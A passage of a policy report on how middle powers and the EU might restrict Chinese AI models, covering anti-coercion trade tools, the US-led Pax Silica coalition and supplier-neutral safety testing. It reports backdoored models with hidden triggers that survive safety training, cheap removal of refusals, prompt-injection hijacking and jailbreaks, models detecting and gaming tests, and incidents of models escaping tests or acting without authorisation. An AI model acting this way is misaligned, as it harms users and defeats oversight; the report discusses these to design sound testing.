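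The Greenland dispute ended even sooner. On 17 January 2026, Trump announced tariffs on eight European countries, six of them in the EU, that opposed American ownership of the island. The rate was to start at 10% in February and rise to 25% in June. The next day, Macron called for the EU to use the instrument. On 21 January, Trump suspended the plan, citing talks with NATO's secretary-general, Mark Rutte. Both the threat of a trade measure and its political aim were explicit, so the case for calling it coercion was strong, but there was no time to examine that case.

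The instrument may have helped to change Trump's mind, but the talks with Rutte had also given him a way out, and share prices had fallen sharply. The EU could also let ordinary counter-tariffs on €93 billion of American goods take effect in early February, many months before it was likely to finish an ACI case. If a European threat did influence Trump, the counter-tariffs were probably more important than the ACI. EU leaders reportedly told the Commission afterwards to speed up its preparations for using the ACI.

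The Commission says in its guidance that the instrument will be most successful if the EU never needs to use it. That is true of any deterrent, but it makes failure hard to recognise. China blocked Nexperia's chips nearly two years after the law came into force, so the instrument evidently did not deter China in that case.

### Changing the procedure

GTPO proposes that the Commission, rather than the Council, decide whether coercion exists, while member states keep control over countermeasures. The Commission would have to open an examination in response to published indicators, such as a sudden fall in one country's exports, as it does more routinely in dumping and subsidy cases. Political control would increase as the EU came closer to imposing countermeasures.

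The proposal deals well with the odd order of the two votes, but it would revive an idea that governments have already rejected. The Commission's original 2021 draft gave the Commission the power to determine that coercion had occurred, and member states insisted on taking that power themselves. They had reason to, because an official finding that China has coerced a member state is a serious accusation, and Beijing may retaliate against the accusation itself. The German Marshall Fund thinks that even opening an investigation would send a major political signal. Governments that lost their vote on the finding could still lobby the Commission in private, so the obligation to examine may matter more than who makes the finding. However, informal coercion would be difficult to capture in published indicators, and Beijing could try to keep its measures just below their thresholds.

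Another option is to keep the vote in the Council but reverse it, so that the Commission's finding stands unless a qualified majority rejects it. In 2024, EU duties on Chinese electric cars took effect with only ten governments in favour, because too few opposed them. Under the current rule, ten votes would not be enough to confirm a finding of coercion. A reversed vote would protect a small victim from other members' indifference, but it would also allow the EU to enter a dispute that most members had declined to support, and Beijing might doubt that such a coalition would last.

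Provisional measures would deal with the delay. In the invented case, the EU could impose temporary duties in September 2027, after the examination, instead of waiting until the following August. It would have to lift them if the Council rejected the finding. Under international law, a country should also generally give notice before it breaks its own obligations in response to another country's breach. Measures that stay within WTO rules would avoid the notice problem. GTPO believes a faster ACI could do much of what France and Germany want from a new emergency instrument.

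All these reforms need a change in the law, which requires the European Parliament's consent and normally a qualified majority in the Council. The governments that would hesitate over a finding of coercion could therefore block them too. The Commission must review the regulation by the end of 2028.

### Sharing the cost

Compensation might win over hesitant governments without changing the voting rules. In the example of the government that voted no, a fund covering 60% of its losses would cut its expected cost from €20 million to €8 million, less than the €10 million it expected to gain. Wolf recommends compensating those whom foreign pressure hurts disproportionately, and GTPO calls for building such payments into the EU's response from the outset.

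The Commission has been preparing a solidarity mechanism for member states that face coercion or trade retaliation. The mechanism would also support companies moving critical supplies away from China, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *EU is reportedly developing 'solidarity instrument' amid trade differences with China* (Chen, 2026). Its funding was unresolved in July 2026, when member states were arguing over the EU's next long-term budget.

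Compensation would be manageable for a dispute like the hypothetical one. Paying half of the exporters' €320 million loss would cost about 36 cents per EU resident. A long stoppage of German car factories could cost many times more, and a fund sized for a cheese dispute would quickly run out. As with a promise of joint retaliation, governments would also want some say over which national restrictions qualify. Limiting the fund to restrictions that the Commission had reviewed beforehand would help, but countries would lose some freedom to set their own.

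### The package of December 2026

EU leaders asked the Commission for new trade instruments at their summit on 15 and 16 October 2026, shortly after a joint request from France and Germany. Germany had long resisted such measures. The EU's trade deficit with China had passed €360 billion, but Eyal (2026) noted in *Why a ‘killer switch’ to tackle Europe’s trade issues with China* that there was no consensus on what a trade cut-off would mean in practice.

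The Commission scheduled its proposals for 9 December. Euronews' *'Kill switch', diversification, connected cars* (2026), published the day before, listed a "kill switch" against economic coercion, a fast-track tool for diversifying supplies, security rules for connected cars and quicker trade defence. The kill switch is the part closest to the ACI. On 30 November, trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič described it as a way to limit access to the single market where the EU's interests require it, according to B.T.'s *EU-Kommission er snart klar med nyt handelsinstrument over for Kina* (2026). He called it country-neutral and avoided naming China. B.T. expected it to let the Commission act before finishing an investigation. Ma's *EU reportedly nears new trade tool to restrict market access* (2026) says it is provisionally named "ReadyEU" and reports that it could block services as well as goods.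 If so, the EU might be able to use it against hosted Chinese AI.

The instrument's purpose was still unclear just before publication. Euronews presented it as a defence against coercion, while B.T. expected it to deal with unfair competition. The difference matters to a government restricting AI, because a tool against cheap imports would not help a country whose exports China was blocking unless the law also let the EU use it in response to political pressure.

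In *Europe needs new trade tools*, Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026) support new instruments for dependence on single suppliers and for industrial overcapacity, which existing law handles badly. They argue that the EU already has the tools it needs against coercion and lacks only the will to use them. They are right about the range of measures, since a kill switch could hardly do more than the ACI's ten categories allow. But the ACI is slow, as the Nexperia case showed, and governments may find it easier to act under a law that doesn't require them to accuse China of coercion.

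The diversification tool could reduce the harm China can do. Zurstrassen and Schaupp explain that EU customs codes are detailed enough to single out specific products, so a neutral rule about excessive reliance on one supplier could apply mainly to Chinese goods without naming China. Companies worry about the expense. A deputy head of the business federation BusinessEurope says in Global Times' *EU's reported China deterrence plans risk hurting competitiveness* (2026) that companies are already doing all they can to keep costs down.

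In early November, before the details were available, Beijing threatened to retaliate if the EU restricted access to its market, according to Euronews' *China threatens EU with retaliation as EU mulls “kill-switch”* (2026). Read literally, the ACI might cover this threat, because China was warning of trade measures to stop the EU from adopting a law. But the Commission would be unwise to claim that it does, because countries routinely say they will answer new trade barriers with their own, and so does the EU.

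None of the package was law on 8 December. The Commission can only propose such laws, and the Parliament and the member states then have to agree on them. Zurstrassen and Schaupp think new instruments may not be ready until well into 2027. Until then, a member state that restricts Chinese AI and faces trade pressure has to rely on the ACI as it stands and whatever help its partners improvise.

### What other middle powers have

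Middle powers outside the EU mostly rely on measures that reduce the damage from coercion. Japan's economic security law of 2022 supports domestic supplies of critical goods, and South Korea has a public fund for securing supply chains. Canada's cabinet can quickly impose surtaxes in response to another country's trade measures. Australia responded to Chinese duties on barley and wine by bringing cases at the WTO and looking for other buyers. Chatham House's *Safeguarding the UK against economic coercion* (2026) looks to these four countries and the EU for ideas that Britain could use.

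A government acting alone doesn't need to win 15 votes, but losing access to that country's market would hurt China less than losing access to the EU's. The ACI may help such countries get European support. Article 7 requires the Commission to consult or cooperate with non-EU countries facing the same or similar coercion, which can include coordinating responses. If Canada and an EU member restricted the same Chinese model and China punished both, the Commission would have a legal basis for planning a joint response with Canada.

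## Bans by country of origin and the American-led coalition

A country-of-origin ban restricts an AI model because of where its developer is based, regardless of how well the model performs in tests. Several American politicians want more such bans in the United States, and since April 2026 the US government has been trying to draw other countries away from Chinese AI. A middle power that adopts such a ban therefore has to consider whether the Chinese government will see the decision as independent or as directed by the United States.

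### The case for judging a model by its origin

The legal argument is that a Chinese developer can't refuse to help the state with intelligence work. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, so a company has little chance of challenging such an order, and it can keep its promise to protect foreign users' data only if Beijing lets it. American and French companies may also receive secret orders, but they can contest them in court, and the orders usually come from an ally of the country considering the ban.

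This argument is strongest for hosted services. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that even John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairmen of the two House committees that investigated Chinese models, accept that running downloaded models on American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending data to China. But the Chinese state could order a developer to alter the next version before publishing it.

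Such an alteration could be very hard to find. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A tester who doesn't know the trigger has to find it by luck. If the trigger appeared in one of every million ordinary prompts, 10,000 random tests would have a 99% chance of missing it, and a saboteur could choose a much rarer trigger.

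There is some evidence of a related problem in Chinese models. Bot Mutiny reports that the House investigators cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. This doesn't show that anyone planted the flaw, which could be an accidental result of training the models to avoid those topics. Ordinary testing also found it. Any model could contain a hidden trigger, wherever it comes from, so the case for a rule based on origin depends on who might want to plant one and who could be forced to.

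An origin rule is also quick to apply, because a purchasing officer doesn't have to test a model as long as the seller says truthfully who made it. Alibaba has released more than 460 open-weight Qwen models, according to *The U.S. government wants allies to pick a side* (Lazarus, 2026). A single team that spent two weeks testing each would need almost 18 years. In practice the team would test only the most popular ones, but many users would have moved on to newer versions by the time it finished.

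CNAS argues that governments should judge Chinese systems by what they can do rather than by how far they trail American ones, because a model can be good enough to create a dangerous dependence without being the best. The argument is persuasive for a hospital that relies on a Chinese hosted service, but much less so for one that runs an old copy of Qwen to sort its mail. A ban based on country of origin treats both hospitals the same, and complying with it doesn't show that the replacement is safe.

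### What the House chairmen propose

Moolenaar and Garbarino's committees investigated for seven months. They collected documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and received classified briefings. Their report has no legal force, but it is the fullest recent statement of the American case for origin rules.

It contains 12 recommendations, which the House Homeland Security Committee groups under five aims: building an American alternative, knowing which models are running, sharing information about threats, penalising developers that copy American models, and setting lasting rules with allies. Two of the recommendations are bans by origin. One would keep Chinese-developed models out of federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver procedure. The other would keep them out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Airbnb could still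 use Qwen to answer its guests under both bans. Even these strong critics of Chinese AI ask for the second and third rungs of the ladder of restrictions, well short of a ban on the whole market.

Some of their most alarming evidence supports a different conclusion. They report that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu can build complete cyberattack tools without human help. It originally refused about 95% of harmful requests, but its safeguards could be weakened for an estimated $4,400, after which it refused only 3% to 6%. This is a serious danger, but anyone could try to do the same to an American open-weight model. As with the break-ins at South Korean banks, a rule on who may use the model at work would not stop an attacker.

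The chairmen also found that the best American open-weight model ranked tenth, behind six Chinese ones, in the latest independent ranking they reviewed. In early December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged Congress to preserve access to open-weight models, partly because they lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The chipmaker Nvidia earns money whichever country's models run on its chips. Its head, Jensen Huang, had already dismissed concerns about Chinese models and argued that people should use excellent open-source models (Just Security, 2026, *Test, Standardize, Restrict*).

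### How a ban works in practice

In a ban, a government can name a company, as the United States did with DeepSeek, or a country. A ban on one company is easy to understand and offends Beijing less, but users can switch the next day to another Chinese developer that carries the same legal risks. Naming a country prevents this but requires a test of a company's nationality. A test based on headquarters is easy to apply, but a company can easily move its headquarters. Manus, a company founded in China that sells an AI agent, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and its product combined American and Chinese models. A test based on ownership would be harder to evade, but it could also cover a European developer with a large Chinese shareholder.

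A ban by country of origin has to specify when a model built on a Chinese one no longer counts as Chinese. Other developers have made more than 300,000 models from Qwen, according to Lazarus, and Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a model from China's Moonshot.

If the rule covers every model that contains Chinese weights, a European company that has spent millions of euros retraining Qwen would have to start again with another model. If it exempts heavily retrained models, it weakens the main security argument, because the Anthropic experiment showed that hidden behaviour can survive further training. A government could apply the strict rule to power grids and hospitals, where hidden behaviour would do the most harm, and let other businesses use retrained models.

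Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, also complicates bans by country of origin. A model trained on Qwen's answers may reproduce some of Qwen's behavior without containing any of its weights. But American officials say that leading Chinese models were partly trained on the answers of American ones. A ban that also covered models trained on Chinese models' outputs would soon have to include models whose training history nobody could reconstruct, so a ban based only on weights is more practical.

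**How to trace a modified model.** The House chairmen propose a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models inside a product. An inspector who has a product's weights can compare them with Qwen's, since light retraining barely changes most of them. A customer who rents the product as a service can't see the weights and has to rely on clues in its answers or on what the seller says. According to IANS, Composer 2's Chinese base became public only after an independent developer identified it. Because most of its software suppliers are foreign, a middle power may find false declarations easier to punish through purchasing contracts than in criminal courts.

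Security researchers need exemptions from a ban so they can run the models to find their flaws, and some public bodies may need them because they have no workable substitute. An exemption with an expiry date gives those bodies time to switch. But each exemption also makes the ban harder to defend diplomatically. If a government calls Chinese models a threat to national security and then lets its largest companies keep using them, Beijing can argue that the real purpose was to protect competitors.

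DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It told investigators that replacing one that was embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could replace most of the others almost immediately. A sensible rule would therefore set a short deadline for simple uses and a longer one for embedded models.

The one-off cost should be manageable. If five engineers, each costing $200,000 a year, spent six months replacing one embedded model, the work would cost $500,000. A thousand such replacements would cost $500 million, a tenth of what Congress provided to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment. The staffing figures and the number of replacements are invented, and the estimate excludes the added annual cost if the substitutes were more expensive to run.

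### Washington's campaign abroad

The United States has made its case to other governments through one diplomatic cable, two public declarations and a letter it may not have sent. China has founded its own organisation.

| Initiative | Date | Countries | What it involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | Seven at first, about 25 by August 2026 | Non-binding cooperation on AI supply chains |
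| Distillation cable | April 2026 | American diplomatic posts worldwide | Warnings to governments about Chinese models |
| AI Opportunity Statement | June 2026 | 35 | Symbolic agreement on a shared approach to AI |
| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization | July 2026 | 29 founders, more since | China's organisation for AI cooperation |
| Draft letter | Reported in August 2026 | The 35 signatories of the June statement | A demand to choose between Pax Silica and rival bodies |

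The US State Department told American diplomats in a cable to raise concerns about distillation with their foreign counterparts. The cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Its stated purpose was to warn of the risks of using distilled models and to "lay the groundwork for potential follow-up", according to the Reuters report *US State Dept orders global warning about alleged China AI thefts*, carried by GMA News. China's embassy in Washington had already called similar White House accusations "baseless allegations".

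The State Department complained both that Chinese companies had stolen from American ones and that distillation strips out security protections and produces models that look as good as the originals only on selected tests. Such theft harms Anthropic and OpenAI much more than a ministry in Prague or Canberra. Foreign users have more reason to care about the second complaint, but they could check it by testing the models, without knowing how they were trained.

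American agencies strengthened the accusation in September, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA assessed that six leading Chinese developers had run industrial-scale distillation campaigns, probably with their government's awareness. Yet by mid-October Washington had not put any Chinese developer on its Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). It was urging other governments to act on distillation but had not yet settled on a penalty itself.

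### What members of Pax Silica have agreed to

Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States founded Pax Silica. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, counts 25 signatories as of August 2026, while Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. The totals probably differ because the two sources define full membership differently.

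The *Pax Silica Declaration* does not mention China, ban any AI model or oblige members to help a partner under Chinese pressure. Its closest passage to a restriction covers cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies" to protect critical infrastructure from undue access, influence or control. Each member still decides its own policy. The signatories also say they will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. This is not a guarantee, and the American order that cut off Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 also applied to citizens of Pax Silica members.

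The group has produced few practical results. Bean supports it but says that critics find it unfocused and too centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. One project, Pax Pass, would speed up customs checks on AI hardware shipped through Panama. Another would build an industrial park for AI in the Philippines. These could eventually give members new suppliers, but they would not help an exporter that lost its Chinese customers next month.

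The AI Opportunity Statement, formally the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, is broader still. Its signatories commit to policies that promote growth over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reported that Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of the initiative, said at the signing that governments should not see AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". The statement therefore gives little support to a government that wants to ban Qwen.

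### The letter telling countries to choose

In August 2026, Reuters reported on an undated State Department draft for the 35 signatories of the Pax Silica Declaration. The draft's central demand is that they not hold "membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". An American official confirmed to Reuters that countries that also join China's framework would be shut out of the American coalition, according to the version of the report in The Jerusalem Post.

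Reuters quotes no demand that countries stop using Chinese models. Under the draft as quoted, Japan could let its companies run DeepSeek and still meet the condition, as long as it stayed out of China's organisation. Headlines about choosing a side in the AI race made the demand sound much broader. The published passages don't mention China, although Lazarus called the move "explicitly designed" to deprive it of chips, models and minerals. Reuters presented that aim as what Washington hoped to achieve by making countries choose.

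The threat also affects countries unevenly. Roughly ten of the 35 signed only the June statement, not the Pax Silica Declaration, so they have no membership to lose. Washington could refuse to admit them later, but that would matter only to those that want to join.

Washington does not appear to have sent the letter by early December, and no partner is known to have answered it formally. The State Department would not comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". It may have changed the text or dropped the idea, especially since the United States and China opened their own dialogue on AI in September.

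Partners' statements before the leak suggest that many would dislike the choice. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios in June that the country wanted "strategic autonomy" through work with trusted partners. The EU stressed its own digital sovereignty after the Anthropic order. Helberg, by contrast, called the pursuit of digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive". A country that wants to rely less on both powers could face objections from each.

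### China's organisation and Kazakhstan's double membership

China set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. It is outside the United Nations system, although the UN secretary-general attended the signing. Its founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan, according to Caixin Global (2026). Representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed the founding agreement two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

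RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists wider access to AI technologies and services, and safe and ethical AI, among the organisation's aims. China has separately promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes and seminars over five years. This may be worth more to a poor country than access to an American-led investment group in which it has little to invest.

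Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and the Chinese organisation. It joined Pax Silica in June, and American officials welcomed it as the first member from Central Asia and a source of critical minerals. A month later it became a founding member of the Chinese organisation. Kazakhstan borders both China and Russia, so it has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with everyone. Expelling it would deprive the American-led coalition of a supplier of the minerals it exists to secure, but doing nothing would show other members that they can join both groups. The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* therefore regards Kazakhstan as the test of whether Washington would carry out its threat.

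Indonesia poses a similar difficulty. The second phase of Pax Pass is meant to include it, although it helped found China's organisation and has not joined Pax Silica. A strict rule against joining both groups would shut out countries that Washington needs for its own projects.

Chinese commentators see the letter as coercion. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble* (Qi and Yin, 2026) quotes Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies, who accused Washington of drawing a "digital curtain" through the world market. The article appeared in *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, so the comments indicate how Beijing wants others to see the dispute rather than what it plans to do. They suggest that Beijing would see a partner's ban on Chinese AI as part of the same campaign if the ban came soon after an American demand.

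### What the coalition does to exposure

A large coalition could make each member safer if all of them restricted Chinese models in the same way. Suppose 20 countries did so and Beijing was prepared to punish three, chosen at random. Each would face a 15% chance of punishment. The government in the decision rule's invented example would lose $600 million after trade diversion if punished, so its expected loss would be $90 million. That is just below the $100 million its restriction is worth, so it could go ahead.

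However, Beijing would probably pick the weakest members. It might also punish more of them if it thought the bans were Washington's idea, because giving way to one ban would encourage the United States to organise another. If it punished five countries instead of three, the average risk would rise to 25% and the expected loss to $150 million, and the restriction would no longer be worthwhile. None of this protection exists yet, because members of Pax Silica have not promised to restrict anything.

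Following Washington can occasionally help a country, as it may have helped Britain over Huawei. It did not help Canada, which matched an American surtax on Chinese electric cars but was soon in trade disputes with both China and the United States.

American support would have to be very reliable to change a small country's decision. Suppose the United States promised the hypothetical government $240 million in compensation if China applied economic pressure. With a 25% chance of pressure, the restriction would be worthwhile only if the government was at least 83% sure that Washington would pay. Washington's lukewarm support for Japan, a founding member of Pax Silica, doesn't justify that much confidence.

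A government can join Pax Silica, restrict Chinese AI models, or do both. If it does both, it would be wise to make the two decisions at different times and publish its own evidence for the restriction. Beijing might still blame Washington, but the government could show its exporters, and any partner it asked for help, that it had its own reasons.

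## Safety criteria that apply to every supplier

Instead of banning Chinese models, a government can publish safety-based criteria for testing, security and data handling that every supplier, whatever its country, must meet to stay in the market. Supporters expect Beijing to resent such criteria less than a ban, particularly if several countries adopt them together.

### How common criteria would work

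Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to read incoming email and book appointments. The supplier, or the hospital if it downloaded the model, sends the exact version to a recognised laboratory, which runs tests that the participating countries have agreed on. For this job, the most important test measures hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in a message and the agent obeys them instead of its user. The laboratory reports how often the attacks succeeded, and the health regulator compares the result with the limit for that use.

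The limits have to differ by use. A hidden instruction could make an agent with access to patient records and email leak those records, but a model that only translates leaflets has no records to leak. A single pass mark would be either too strict for harmless work, needlessly ruling out cheap models, or too lenient for dangerous work.

The supplier would also have to show where requests, logs and backups go and who can read them. Contracts and network records prove part of this, but a regulator can't easily inspect what a foreign company's staff do on their own computers. The best proof is a set-up in which the developer never receives the data. A test result applies only to the version the laboratory tested, so the supplier must not update the model without the customer's consent and a new test.

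Some faults appear only in use, so suppliers and users would have to report incidents. Several recent examples come from American developers. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during badly configured tests, and one of them, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Schwab and colleagues note that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people during its tests.

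Under mutual recognition, each country accepts the others' laboratory results, so a supplier pays for one set of tests. Each country can still set its own limits. But suppliers will look for the most lenient laboratory, so the countries would have to assign laboratories themselves or repeat some of the tests.

Finally, a supplier that failed would receive written reasons and have time to fix the fault and be tested again. It could also appeal to an independent body. The regulator could suspend a dangerous system in the meantime.

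### What tests of Chinese models have found

The longest series of government tests comes from CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the US standards institute. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on leading American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away passwords. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

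A hospital could use these findings. But the evaluation also marked DeepSeek down for performance, cost and adoption, which have little to do with safety, and the US commerce secretary presented it as a test of "American vs. adversary AI". If a foreign regulator relied on the evaluation, Beijing could easily object, even though the testers used the same attacks on every model.

CAISI's later results were more mixed.

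| Model | Published | Security and political content | Capability and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | R1-0528 was 12 times as likely to be hijacked as leading American models | Best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Agreed with about 26% of official Chinese talking points in Chinese, 7% in English | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
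| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | None reported | About eight months behind, but cheaper than a similar American model on five of seven benchmarks |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | No public hijacking attack worked | Similar to an American model from December 2025 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks | 32% on a test of building attacks, against 24% for GLM-5.2 |

GLM-5.2 comes from Z.ai, a Chinese company formerly called Zhipu. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested each model with whichever of 31 public hijacking attacks worked best against it, hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents. The attack never succeeded against GLM-5.2. The model also withstood newly devised attacks for longer than other open-weight models, though not for as long as closed American ones. A ban on all Chinese models because of the DeepSeek results would have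 kept out GLM-5.2, whereas a limit on successful hijackings could have let it in.

The same assessment found that GLM-5.2 had weaker safeguards against misuse. The model answered more sensitive biological questions than the American models, and it never refused in ten tasks that involved building working cyberattacks. Such refusals protect the public from malicious users, but they do little for a hospital whose own staff operate the model, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove them. A rule for hospitals and power grids should therefore put much more weight on resistance to hijacking than on refusals.

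Common criteria should include some tests that no supplier has seen, because suppliers' own results are a poor substitute for independent testing. DeepSeek's figures put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, while CAISI (2026) found it comparable to one about eight months old. On a public software benchmark, V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, scored 81%. On an unpublished one, the scores were 44% and 78%. DeepSeek did concede in its technical paper that V4 trailed the frontier by three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

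CAISI combines its benchmarks with a formula from school testing:

chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. On CAISI's published scale, where a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. A gap this large does not justify forbidding others to use V4 Pro, though it may be a good reason not to buy it.

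UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after Moonshot released the model, which shows that two governments can test together quickly. Kimi K3 gained full control of the target in none of 41 tasks based on flaws in the Chrome browser, while the leading American models did so in 20 on average. The report scored GLM-5.2 at 24% on this benchmark, although CAISI had scored it at 21.4% earlier in the month. A regulator with a 22% limit would have reached opposite decisions about GLM-5.2 two weeks apart, so any limit needs a margin for error.

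### Tests outside the United States

ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI built COMPL-AI to score models against the requirements of the EU's AI Act. ITPro's *Looking to use DeepSeek R1 in the EU?* reported that two smaller versions of DeepSeek R1 fell short of some of those requirements. One was built on Alibaba's Qwen and the other on Meta's Llama, an American model, so the second would be hard to classify by nationality.

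The results of political content tests depend heavily on the language of the questions. CEPA describes an audit in which Policy Genome asked six models seven questions about the war in Ukraine. DeepSeek's English and Ukrainian answers were largely accurate, but several of its Russian answers repeated Kremlin talking points. For *Europe, we have a problem*, Mendès France (2026) collected more than 4,400 answers from models that European companies offer. Mistral Medium, a French model, denied the existence of camps in Xinjiang in 69 of 70 answers in Chinese and in none of ten in French and English. GLM, which Mistral also sells, responded to English questions with propaganda or a refusal 47% of the time. This was one writer's own test with deliberately sensitive questions, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use. But a rule on political content that applied only to PRC-origin AI systems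 would have missed Mistral Medium's denials.

In October 2026, two EU bodies confirmed that they were testing Chinese open-weight models. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was trying a couple of them. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, was comparing several with leading American and European systems on its own secure computers (Stanciuc, 2026, *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*). The officials announced no results, and one said that safety was not the centre's main focus. But the centre is studying Chinese, American and European models together, as common criteria would require.

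The centre had not needed to ask the Chinese developers for anything. ENISA, by contrast, spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos, The Next Web reported. The Commission's AI Office had earlier held talks with Anthropic without obtaining the model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. If common criteria required every supplier to let independent testers examine its model, the most secretive American developers might have more trouble complying than Alibaba.

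### What tests cannot show

If a model resists all of 300 independent hijacking attempts, the testers can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 1%. But this holds only for attacks like the ones they tried, and real attackers will invent others. CAISI therefore advises testers to keep adapting their attacks, even against systems that have learned to resist the known ones.

Random tests would also probably miss a hidden trigger. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models may differ in ways ordinary evaluations don't detect, which is a reasonable argument for caution about using them in a power grid's control room.

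Models can also recognise when they are being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported that within a few months Chinese models had gone from almost never noticing tests to noticing them nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. If a model behaves better whenever it suspects a test, its results will make it look safer than it is. In one set of cybersecurity challenges, CAISI also caught models using solutions from the internet, GPT-5 three times and OpenAI's o3 once, but caught none of the Chinese models it checked doing so.

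Testing a downloaded model shows little about the hosted service. CAISI ran the Chinese weights on its own servers and did not test Z.ai's or DeepSeek's APIs, where the companies may add filters or run a different version. In the security tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI left on the American models' extra filters, as the public receives them. That comparison is fair for someone choosing between a hosted American model and a Chinese one run on their own hardware, but it doesn't show whether DeepSeek's app is safe.

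A test also cannot predict what a government will order a developer to do next year. Chinese experts have proposed keeping the most sensitive models within China or unreleased, according to The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models*, and the US government has already cut off foreigners' access to two American models. Customers therefore need a fallback whether their supplier is Chinese or American.

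### A sample rule for critical infrastructure

The rule below turns these criteria into duties for operators of power grids, water supplies, hospitals and payment systems. Its numbers are invented.

1. **Scope.** The rule applies to every AI system an operator uses, whatever the developer's or host's country.
2. **Uses.** Level 1 covers work without confidential data or access to other systems. Level 2 covers confidential data, with a person approving each action. Level 3 covers systems that act without approval.
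3. **Tests.** A recognised laboratory tests the exact version with the operator's own settings. The hijacking rate must be below 5% for Level 2 and below 1% for Level 3, at 95% confidence.
4. **Data.** At Levels 2 and 3, the developer must have no access to the operator's data, and the data must stay on machines in participating countries.
5. **Updates.** Nobody may change the model without the operator's consent and a new test of the affected functions.
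6. **Continuity.** At Levels 2 and 3, essential work must be able to continue for 30 days if the developer or its government withdraws access.
7. **Incidents.** Operators and hosts report serious incidents within 72 hours, and the regulator informs its partners.
8. **Recognition.** Results from a partner's recognised laboratory count unless the regulator has specific evidence against them.
9. **Repair and appeal.** A supplier that fails gets written reasons, 90 days to correct the fault and an independent appeal. The regulator may suspend use meanwhile if the danger is serious.

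Suppose a hospital considers three systems for its appointments agent, which handles patient data.

| Requirement | DeepSeek's hosted service | GLM-5.2 on the hospital's servers | American hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | Untested as a service | Promising, but needs more attempts | Probably passes |
| Data | Fails, since DeepSeek stores requests in China | Passes | Fails if the developer can read requests |
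| Updates | Fails unless the hospital can fix the version | Passes | Fails unless the hospital can fix the version |
| Continuity | Needs a fallback | Passes | Needs a fallback |
| Likely result | Level 1 only | Level 2, possibly Level 3 | Level 1 on ordinary terms, higher with a special contract |

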